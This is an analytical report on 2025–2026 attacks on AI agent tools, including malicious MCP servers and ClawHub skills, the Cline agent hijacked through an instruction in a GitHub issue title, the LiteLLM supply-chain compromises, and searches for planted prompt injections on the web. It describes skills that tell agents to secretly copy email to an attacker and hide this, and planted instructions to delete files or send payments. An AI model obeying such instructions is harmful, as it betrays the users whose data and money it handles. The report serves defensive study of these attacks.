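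This dependence on sensors affects which flaws can be confirmed. Many companies watch for attacks on internet-facing gateways, so if a well-known LiteLLM flaw stayed off the list for a year, that would be fairly good evidence that attackers had little interest in it. An absence of a few weeks is much weaker evidence. LiteLLM's token flaw was still unlisted when Wiz published its report on 27 August, and CISA added it six days later.

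For tools on users' own machines, even a long absence from the list of exploited flaws is weak evidence that a flaw hasn't been exploited. An attack on a local MCP server or an editor extension may leave traces only on the victim's laptop, and investigators can match it to a CVE entry only if they work out which program let the attacker in. If the victim's company finds a stolen password and only resets it, the flaw will stay off the list.

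## Malicious packages, skills and servers in public registries

An attacker who can get people to install malicious software doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability, so the KEV catalog is a poor source of evidence for these attacks. The software itself is better evidence, though it rarely shows who installed it.

### The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their applications. Postmark had published the code for its MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The first 15 versions let an agent send email and did nothing else. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an address belonging to the developer, which neither the sender nor the intended recipients would have noticed.

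Koi Security, which sells software for vetting packages, found the line after its scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which did not protect people who had already installed it. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and that its own service was unaffected. The developer had impersonated Postmark, whereas in some other attacks the intruder takes over a legitimate package.

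Koi and Postmark both say the package earned trust over 15 harmless versions. By the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), it had only two days to do so, because the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* also dates the malicious update to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the hidden recipient had been in place for about eight days.

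Only the download figures are measurements. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and ThaiCERT put the total at 1,643. That total includes the harmless versions and any automated downloads. Koi then assumed that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day, and 300 × 50 = 15,000

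Koi called its range of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a "guestimate". ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quotes Koi's co-founder giving the range without saying that it is a guess. A real count may be possible, because the package sent mail through its users' Postmark accounts and Postmark's delivery records should show how many messages carried the extra recipient. Postmark advised users to check their own logs and published no total.

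### ClawHavoc and its three totals

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Users can add skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 more. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

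The typical ClawHavoc skill contained no malware. It posed as a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser, and came with hundreds of lines of plausible documentation. The documentation told the user, under a heading such as "Prerequisites", to install a helper program first. The Windows version of the helper came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not open. Mac users had to paste a terminal command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Antiy points out that people who set up AI tools are used to installing extra components, so the request would not have seemed strange.

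Reports of the campaign give three different totals:

- **341** comes from Koi's first audit, which covered 2,857 skills. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of the 341 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer.
- **824** comes from an update that Koi Security (2026) published on 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.
- **1,184** is Antiy's count of malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history up to 5 February, including those already taken down.

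Antiy's total of 1,184 is the largest, although it is 11 days older than Koi's 824. Antiy probably counted every version of a skill separately. One of its tables lists 677 packages from the busiest account, but its timeline lists 354 skills. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found 354 skills from that account (*From Instructions to Exploits*, 2026). They found 198 from the second busiest, for which Antiy lists 390 packages. Using the skill counts for these two accounts reduces Antiy's total to 669.

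The figures for harm are much less well supported. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) attributes 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency to ClawHavoc, without a source for either number. The installations may actually be downloads, because they average 209 for each of the 1,184 packages. That is similar to Antiy's count of 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious packages that were still online, an average of 238. Tencent also reports that researchers at the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in.

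Tencent's arithmetic elsewhere in the report is unreliable too. It says that 27,818 of nearly 50,000 skills, or 74.6%, requested network access, but those numbers give about 56%. The $2.3 million figure may be correct, but Tencent names no victims or wallets, so readers can't check it.

### Four censuses of malicious skills

Koi's first audit found that 11.9% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. Academic teams have since examined many more skills and found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers two registries that index skills hosted on GitHub. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven registries, including ClawHub, while Zhao and colleagues studied ClawHub alone.

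| Study | Where and when | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, about March 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

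The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. The choice of registry explains part of the difference, because ClawHavoc targeted ClawHub, which Liu and colleagues did not study. In Wang and colleagues' data, 230 of 37,858 ClawHub entries were malicious (0.61%), compared with 170 of 126,920 entries from the other six registries (0.13%).

The date of the count matters even more. Koi counted just after the bulk upload, when ClawHub was still small. By 20 April, the number of skills examined was 23 times as large, but the number confirmed as malicious had less than doubled. The 0.95% may also overstate the share of malicious skills a user would have encountered that day. Zhao and colleagues' snapshot included the 552 skills from the two busiest accounts, although Antiy had reported in February that most malicious skills were gone. Either the clean-up had been incomplete or the snapshot included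 skills that ClawHub had hidden from its users.

The teams also had different rules for confirming that a skill was malicious. Liu and colleagues first searched for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake keys, and 762 did something suspicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if two researchers independently agreed that it was, which left 157. Wang and colleagues used software that flagged 620 skills, then confirmed 400 by reading them, without requiring suspicious behavior when a skill was run.

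Both teams covered the skills.rest registry. Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 malicious skills among 25,187 (0.08%), and Wang and colleagues confirmed 58 among 9,643 (0.60%). The stricter rule probably explains some of this sevenfold difference, but the teams also collected their samples in different ways and at different times.

Liu and colleagues describe their count of 157 as a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that about eight (1.9%) were attacks their test had missed. At that rate, about 80 of all the unconfirmed candidates would be attacks, which would raise the share from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that had not activated during the test. The researchers do not say how many of these were malicious. If all of them were, the share would be above 4%.

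### A handful of accounts

Very few publishers produced most of the confirmed malicious skills. Two accounts were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills in Zhao and colleagues' census and 90% of the packages in Antiy's count. In Liu and colleagues' census, one publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Its skills impersonated well-known brands in 15 industries and shared 26 identical lines, including a claim that the user's credentials were never transmitted.

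This explains much of the spread between the censuses. If we leave out the largest campaign or publishers in each, the shares are far closer together:

- Koi: 6 of 2,522 skills, or 0.24%
- Zhao and colleagues: 75 of 65,605, or 0.11%
- Liu and colleagues: 72 of 98,295, or 0.07%

These figures show that the headline percentage depends mainly on whether the sample includes a mass upload. They are not better estimates of the danger, since the skills left out were malicious too. The percentage also depends on how researchers treat copies. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, which reduced 164,778 entries to 150,108, so a skill uploaded 50 times in identical form would count once.

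Because the same few accounts appear in several studies, the totals overlap, as the decoy totals do. The number of accounts, like the number of internet addresses, is also an unreliable count of attackers. However, malicious skills are easier for a registry to remove when a few accounts publish most of them. By 15 July, all the skills from the two busiest ClawHub accounts had disappeared from the public registry, and only 23 of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed were still identifiable there.

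### Scanners disagree about the same skills

Surveys that rely on scanners alone report much higher numbers, because a scanner may flag anything risky. According to Zhao and colleagues, the security company Snyk surveyed 3,984 skills and found at least one security issue in 1,467 and a critical one in 534, but confirmed malicious payloads in only 76, or 1.9%. Wang and colleagues say the same survey documented 1,467 malicious payloads, about 19 times the confirmed number.

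In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on the same skills. They used 3,944 malicious skills, 703 of them from real attackers and most of the rest generated for the study. They also included 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they presumed harmless. The table compares Cisco's Skill Scanner with its language model turned on, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, Snyk's Agent Scan, and VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines.

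| Scanner | Share of all malicious skills caught | Share of the 703 real ones caught | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal performed poorly on the full set but very well on the real attacks, because most of the real skills install malware and it caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that stole credentials in other ways. A registry that judged VirusTotal by its performance against ClawHavoc would be badly prepared for attackers who used other methods.

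False alarms are a bigger problem in a real registry than in a test where half the skills are malicious. The scanner with the best overall score, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones (23%). In a registry of 100,000 skills, about 270 would be malicious at Wang and colleagues' rate. The scanner would flag about 266 of those and 23,400 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 90 would be correct. Popular skills may be unusually likely to be flagged by mistake, but even a much lower false alarm rate would leave reviewers with thousands of harmless skills to check.

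Scanners also tend to do best in tests designed by their own developers. Liu and colleagues reported that 99.6% of their method's detections were correct, but it caught only nine of 100 malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues' own scanner was correct in 95% of its detections in that test, but averaged 62% in Zhao and colleagues' test, where Zhao and colleagues' scanner had the best overall score. The language model a scanner uses can matter as much as the choice of scanner. AI-Infra-Guard caught 94% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4, but 62% of the same skills with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download.

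It can be hard to tell whether a skill is malicious. One PowerPoint skill instructs the agent to run a "backup" script after editing a presentation, and the script sends the file to an outside server. Zhao and colleagues tested seven other scanners on it. Two classified it as harmless, and three either missed it or gave different results depending on the language model. The remaining two detected it but gave some incorrect or irrelevant reasons.

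A researcher rather than a criminal may have made this skill, because the name of the server matches SkillJect, a published research project on attacks through skills. A backdoor that Tencent found on ClawHub, and presents as evidence that attackers can pass the marketplace's checks, may also have been a research sample. Its script was called "poc", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept, and its control server no longer responded. Neither detail establishes who published the skill or why, but a census that classifies skills only by what they do will count research samples as attacks.

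After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. The publisher of one had added 22 megabytes of filler to a text file, because many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal found nothing wrong with the skill. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its five cases show that attackers could get past the checks but not how often they did. Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's product for protecting agents, so the two companies' reports are not fully independent.

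### What the malicious skills do

Most malicious skills deliver ordinary malware. Of the 703 real samples in MalSkillBench, 607 (86%) relied on a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did, and 609 (87%) were meant to install malware. Most of the others stole credentials or files, or tried to gain more control of the machine. About a third of all the samples targeted cryptocurrency. Guo and colleagues conclude that these attacks are largely familiar supply-chain crime in a new format.

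Skills still give attackers an advantage, because the attacker can present each harmful step as part of the task the user requested. A malicious npm package usually just runs when someone installs or loads it. With a skill, the agent may treat reading a password file as part of logging in, for example, or running a stranger's program as part of setting up a helper.

Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) mainly targeted the agent's own instructions, goals or identity. One rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to collect other agents' instructions and recruit those agents to the same project. Another began its instructions with a rule forbidding the agent to explain what it was doing. Guo and colleagues also describe a skill that changed Claude Code's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user had deleted the skill.

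Liu and colleagues found a larger share. In 24 of their 157 skills (15%), the instructions tried to override the user's wishes or the agent's safety rules, and eight of these also downloaded and ran outside code. One was an email skill that told the agent in English to blind-copy the attacker and not mention it to the user, whereas postmark-mcp used JavaScript code to steal email the same way.

Guo and colleagues may have found so few partly because of how they gathered their samples. They started with skills that security companies had already reported, then looked for others by the same publishers and on similar topics. This method would find most of a known campaign but could easily miss a lone skill that nobody had noticed. Two accounts supplied 81% of the samples. The 1.7% is therefore a share of what defenders have caught, and the study's tests show that most scanners are worse at catching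 attacks written as instructions.

Two of the five skills Unit 42 classed as malicious made money through the agent without installing malware. One posed as a financial adviser for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommended them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Unit 42 does not report how much either scheme earned. Another team might not have counted the financial adviser skill as malicious, since human advisers sometimes earn undisclosed commissions too.

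### From publication to stolen money

A hidden email recipient or a fake helper program has no innocent use, so publishing one is strong evidence of hostile intent, unless a researcher put it there. Publication does not prove that anyone was harmed. For a ClawHavoc attack to cause harm, someone has to find and install the skill, the user or the agent has to follow the false instructions, the malware has to get past any antivirus software, and the machine has to hold something worth stealing.

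Investigators can sometimes find signs of harm by tracing money. In late November 2026, the application security company Apiiro described an operation it called MIOU. The Hacker News reports that it included two MCP servers on GitHub disguised as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Traders on these exchanges earn points towards token giveaways, and the servers supposedly checked whether a wallet qualified.

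The malware ran as soon as an agent started the server on a Windows machine. In Apiiro's test, this happened before the agent had called any tool, so reviewing every tool call would not have stopped it. The malware installed one program that stole data and another that watched the clipboard. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the second program replaced it with one of 23 addresses built into the malware, so that the payment would go to the attackers.

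Attackers had targeted ordinary users with malicious MCP servers before. In February 2026 The Hacker News covered a trojanized clone of a tool for data from Oura health-tracking rings. The clone delivered StealC, a password stealer that criminals can buy. Earlier malicious servers, including the Oura clone, came as registry packages or with a separate launcher, whereas the MIOU servers ran their malware directly from a copied GitHub project. Scanners that check only registry packages would not have detected the MIOU malware.

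The MIOU operators also made their projects look popular. One of their projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 (93%) appeared to be fakes the attackers had created in batches, so the number of stars is a poor estimate of the number of victims. A bot made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded code changes.

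Apiiro instead looked at payments to the 23 addresses, which had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, not counting transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The first payments arrived in February. Three other wallets were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough money to cover transaction fees, which suggests the attackers already held the keys. Apiiro did not publish a count of victims.

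The payments, which total $49,900, are much better evidence of harm than a download count, but they do not measure what victims lost. They leave out anything the attackers took with stolen passwords or wallet keys, so the real losses could be much higher. Some of the $49,900 may also have come from people who never used an MCP server, because Apiiro linked the same data-stealing program to an earlier campaign that spread it with a different loader.

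## Compromises with known victims

Some of the best-documented attacks on agent tools began when an intruder took over a product already in use. The makers of two such products, Cline and LiteLLM, have published detailed accounts of how someone released altered software in their names.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is a coding agent for editors and the command line. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up another agent on GitHub to sort incoming issues. This agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could write an issue for it to read. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, compares this to giving every GitHub user access to a command line.

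An attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and get Claude to run code on the machine that GitHub provided for the job. That job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (files stored to speed up later jobs) with the job that published nightly test versions. The attacker could plant altered files in the cache, take control of the nightly job and steal its publishing tokens. Khan's *Clinejection* reports that these tokens could also publish ordinary releases on npm and on two marketplaces for editor extensions.

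| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reports the flaw privately |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his finding; Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm with a stolen token |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline has released a clean version and revoked the token |
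| 24 February | Cline publishes its post-mortem |

Cline did not act on Khan's report for 39 days, but it removed the agent within 30 minutes after he went public. It then replaced its tokens for both extension marketplaces, but deleted the wrong token on npm. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one, which someone used eight days later.

Version 2.3.0 added one command, which installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Rizwan reports that Cline's own program was identical to the previous version, that nobody took user data, and that the editor extensions were unaffected. He doesn't say how many users were affected. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, a news aggregator's summary, reports about 4,000 downloads. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*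 rates the overall impact as low. The impact depended on what the attacker chose to install, and the same command could have installed a password stealer.

The false release was easy to spot by checking how it was published. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, points out that legitimate Cline releases came from an automated process and carried provenance, a signed record that links a package to its source code. Someone had published version 2.3.0 by hand from a user account, without that record.

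### Whether publication helped the attacker

Khan's article may not have caused the attack, although he published it eight days earlier. If the attacker got the token through the issue-sorting agent, they did so either before Khan published or in the half-hour afterwards, before Cline removed the agent. Rizwan also credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in Cline's nightly jobs, which suggests that someone had got in earlier. Rizwan doesn't name the attacker or say when the theft took place.

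If the attacker already had the tokens, delaying publication protected nobody. Khan's publication led Cline to replace two of the three tokens, the ones for the marketplaces, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised release on either marketplace. The attacker used the third token, which Cline had missed. If Khan had kept waiting for an answer, the attacker might have been able to alter the editor extensions as well.

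There is still a case against publishing when he did. The article explained the method before Cline had finished cleaning up, and it may have prompted the attacker to use the npm token while it still worked. A few days' warning of the publication date might have given Cline time to replace its tokens and check each one. But Cline had already had more than five weeks, and it now says it is setting up a disclosure process with deadlines for its own responses.

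Delay makes more sense when thousands of users have to install a fix. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe flaws privately to organisations before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from its public patch. Other users would get those fixes later. At Cline there was no patch for users to install, and only the company could remove the agent and revoke the tokens.

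### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. They did not need the flaws in LiteLLM's server code that CISA has listed.

The March attack started with Trivy, a popular program that scans software for vulnerabilities. According to the Russian magazine Xakep, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy's editor extension and obtained credentials that let it change the project. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, noticed the breach and replaced its secrets but missed some. On 19 March the group used its remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

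LiteLLM's build pipeline, the system that tests and publishes its software, installed Trivy automatically. As Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) explains, this let the attackers steal LiteLLM's tokens for PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They published version 1.82.7 on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon after. LiteLLM says the two were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The next day, Schaumann forwarded the official advisory, PYSEC-2026-2, to a security mailing list (*backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, 2026).

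The discovery was partly luck. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* credits it to Callum McMahon of the company Futuresearch, and says the attack surfaced when the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor. An MCP plugin in Cursor had brought in LiteLLM without his choosing it, according to Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised*, which promotes alternatives to LiteLLM. Someone who checked only the tools they had installed themselves would have missed it.

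LiteLLM replaced its build pipeline within a week. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the new pipeline has isolated environments and stronger security checks. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

On 27 May 2026 LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental internal platform on which agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and identified the key as needing revocation, but nobody revoked it.

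On 10 October, 136 days later, an intruder used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that the agents needed to propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave full control over every repository. The intruder used it to run jobs that collected more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder looked mainly for keys to AI providers' models on LiteLLM's other systems.

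LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM was releasing updates more often than usual and had relaxed the rule, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The intruder could have switched the rule off anyway with the owner's token, and Jensen and Wang think the intruder used two identities to attract less attention in the logs.

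LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, using code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. Checking for a valid signature would not have exposed the attack, although the build record did name the wrong repository. LiteLLM had hardened the pipeline after March, and it worked as designed, but the attacker had the owner's authority.

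Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and in LiteLLM's Docker images for about 50 minutes longer. The malware collected cloud keys and saved browser logins, and looked for the credential files of coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS keys and checking whether the keys gave access to models on Bedrock. In a few environments, the attacker then listed users and permissions.

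Wiz's observations show that the thief used some of the stolen keys, but not what the victims lost. Martin reports that, as of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

LiteLLM's explanation changed within two days. It first suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched vulnerability, but then found GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs. Claude Code sometimes causes such tokens to appear there. LiteLLM has left its first explanation online with a notice that parts of it proved inaccurate. An analyst who classified the case on 22 October would probably have recorded an exploited vulnerability, while the final account describes a leaked key.

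### Three servers that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra workflow server, and a deployment of RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions using a company's documents. Microsoft did not name the systems' owners or estimate their losses.

The attackers probably got into the LiteLLM gateway by combining the flaw in its connection test with the Starlette flaw. They took the master key, provider keys and database password from the running program, then used the password to copy the gateway's records of models and virtual keys. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' miners, and installed a login key so they could return.

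On the RAGFlow server, the attackers altered the application to send them a copy of any new provider key that someone entered. A company that replaced a stolen key there would have given the attackers the new one too. Microsoft found no miner on that server. It has high confidence that the attackers came in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them run code.

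In the Kestra case, the attackers created a workflow that ran their commands. They read passwords and other settings from neighbouring containers and installed a cryptocurrency miner. In its detailed account, Microsoft says with high confidence that they got in through Kestra's login bypass, but in the summary table it says only that the flaw provides "relevant public vulnerability context".

In the three cases, attackers did much the same things on working systems as on Wiz's decoys. Microsoft reconstructed the intrusions from records of the commands that ran on the servers. Three intrusions chosen for a report do not show how many others there were.

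### Malware that used the victims' own assistants

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages for Nx, a tool for building software. Their malware, which researchers call s1ngularity, searched for secrets using AI command-line tools already installed on the victims' machines. Microsoft estimates that about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files were leaked from 225 victims.

An installed assistant can interpret a request such as "find anything that looks like a password", so the attacker doesn't have to anticipate every place where a developer might keep one. The assistant may also already have permission to read the user's files. Using the assistant was only a convenience, though, because the October LiteLLM malware searched for similar secrets with ordinary code. Removing the assistants from the 225 victims' machines would have stopped this particular search but left the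 attackers' code running.

### Downloads, exposed secrets and organisations

Suppose a company's build system installs a malicious package once for each of 200 tests, and every test can access the same ten keys. That adds 200 downloads, ten exposed keys and one affected organisation to the totals. A freelance developer who installs the package once, on a laptop with keys for five clients, adds one download but puts five organisations at risk.

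Reports of the March LiteLLM attack mixed these measures. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* said that hundreds of thousands of devices had received the malware. It said the highest claim for downloads was 500,000, but that nobody knew the real number.

That claim is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's normal traffic. The security company Socket put weekly downloads at about 23 million in October. If they arrive evenly, and if traffic in March was similar, the number in 40 minutes would be:

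23,000,000 × 40 / 10,080 ≈ 91,000

The malicious versions would have needed more than five times the usual traffic to reach 500,000 downloads. Installations could still exceed downloads, because some companies download a package once and distribute it internally.

In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained 153 gigabytes of the stolen data, in 433,909 files. CloudSEK (2026), another security company, announced that the attack had affected about 434,000 pipelines, but it was probably counting files, since Help Net Security reports that its data came from about 434,000 stolen files. One pipeline could produce many files because, according to Future AGI, the malware in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started. Some files may also come from an earlier theft, as TeamPCP had been stealing the same kinds of secrets through Trivy since 19 March.

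Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of the files to 2,488 company domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. That is an average of about 48 files per domain, so counting each file as a separate organisation would overstate the number of identified victims nearly fiftyfold. The figure of 2,488 may be too low, because Hudson Rock did not link the other 73% of the files to a company, and many contain passwords with no sign of whose they are. A name in a file can also point to the wrong company. One file contained an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from the systems of a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

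CloudSEK says that an organisation that appears in the data has not necessarily suffered a breach. A stolen key stops working once its owner revokes it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine, and one of the largest US technology companies told him that it had replaced its secrets long ago. Xakep reports that Beaumont checked and found that almost all of those secrets still worked nearly five months after the theft.

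The October release has no comparable archive. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, which Martin reports as "tens of thousands of users". Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, is more careful, saying that nobody yet knows how many systems installed it. At LiteLLM's usual rate, people and machines would have downloaded about 237,000 copies of all versions while the malicious one was on PyPI. The malicious version's downloads were about a fifth of that, perhaps because many builds were set to install a specific older version.

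### The part that agents played

An attacker can use an agent to gain access, use it to carry out the attack, or target the agent itself. The agent can also be incidental, when the attack would have gone much the same way without it.

| Case | How the attackers got in | Role of the agent or AI tool | Best available count | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious packages | Instrument | 225 victims | Microsoft |
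| Cline, February 2026 | Stolen npm token | Way in, probably | Roughly 4,000 downloads | Rizwan |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI tokens stolen through Trivy | Mostly incidental | Files linked to 2,488 domains | Help Net Security |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked key to an agent platform | Prize | About 49,000 downloads | Jensen and Wang |
| LiteLLM gateway, reported August 2026 | Flaws in an exposed server | Prize | One deployment | Microsoft |
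| RAGFlow, reported August 2026 | Exposed server, flaw unknown | Prize | One deployment | Microsoft |
| Kestra, reported August 2026 | Login bypass | Mostly incidental | One deployment | Microsoft |

Some of these labels are debatable. The March malware took AI providers' keys along with everything else, so LiteLLM was a valuable target even if TeamPCP reached it through a much broader campaign. In October, the intruder also got in partly through the agent platform, but logged in with a key and did not have to manipulate an agent.

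Commentators have emphasised how conventional the October attack was. Neely writes that it "involved no model at all", and Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* calls the method of entry ordinary. Some people claim more broadly that most compromises of agent tools are ordinary supply-chain attacks that happened to hit AI software.

Four of the seven cases are supply-chain attacks, but this proportion is unreliable because the list includes only cases that somebody investigated and described in public. A malicious release is much harder to keep quiet than a break-in at one company's server. The attackers mostly used old methods: stolen tokens, poisoned updates and flaws in exposed servers. In the Cline case, Rizwan considers only the combination of techniques new.

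The weaker part of the claim is that the attackers merely happened to hit AI software. Of the four supply-chain attacks, this clearly describes only the one in March, which would have worked just as well against any other package that used Trivy. The October intruder was looking for access to models. The Nx malware used AI assistants, though a script could have replaced them. At Cline, the tokens were exposed because an agent followed instructions in an issue title. Careless automation without a language model can also run a stranger's text as code, but Cline had given this agent a command line so that it could decide what to do with each issue.

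Unrevoked secrets were a more common cause than manipulated agents. In all three supply-chain attacks of 2026, a company knew that an intruder might have its secrets and failed to revoke them all. Aqua Security missed some of Trivy's, Cline deleted the wrong token, and LiteLLM left its master key active for months. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

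## Instructions planted by real attackers

The attacker who compromised Cline probably got in through an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection many times, but of the compromises described above, Cline's is the only one in which it seems to have given the attacker access. In 2026 several teams looked for other cases, mostly by searching websites for instructions aimed at AI systems.

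### What the searches found

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and had people check the results. Most of the early matches were in articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

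Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 such phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

The sites' operators wrote 81% of these instructions. Outsiders wrote the rest, with 17.6% in material that a site hosted for someone else, such as job postings, and 1.8% in comments and other visitor posts. The GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated also relied on text that an outsider had posted on a site the user trusted.

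Two security companies described individual cases. Unit 42 reported 13 in March, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reported ten that Forcepoint had found on live websites. The table gives examples of the planted instructions.

| Purpose | What the text asked an AI system to do | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | Print the word "cabbage" five million times | Unit 42 |
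| Keeping AI systems away | Open a page of text that never finishes loading | Google |
| Promotion | Write only positive reviews of a spa | Unit 42 |
| Getting a job | Rate the site's owner as extremely qualified | Unit 42 |
| Fraud | Approve an advertisement for fake "military glasses" | Unit 42 |
| Payment | Send $5,000 through a PayPal link | Unit 42 and Sewani |
| Data theft | Hand over a secret key | Sewani |
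| Destruction | Delete all the files on the user's machine | Google |

In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was making the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by the requested action, so it classes a hidden instruction to "delete your database" as critical even if no agent is likely to obey it.

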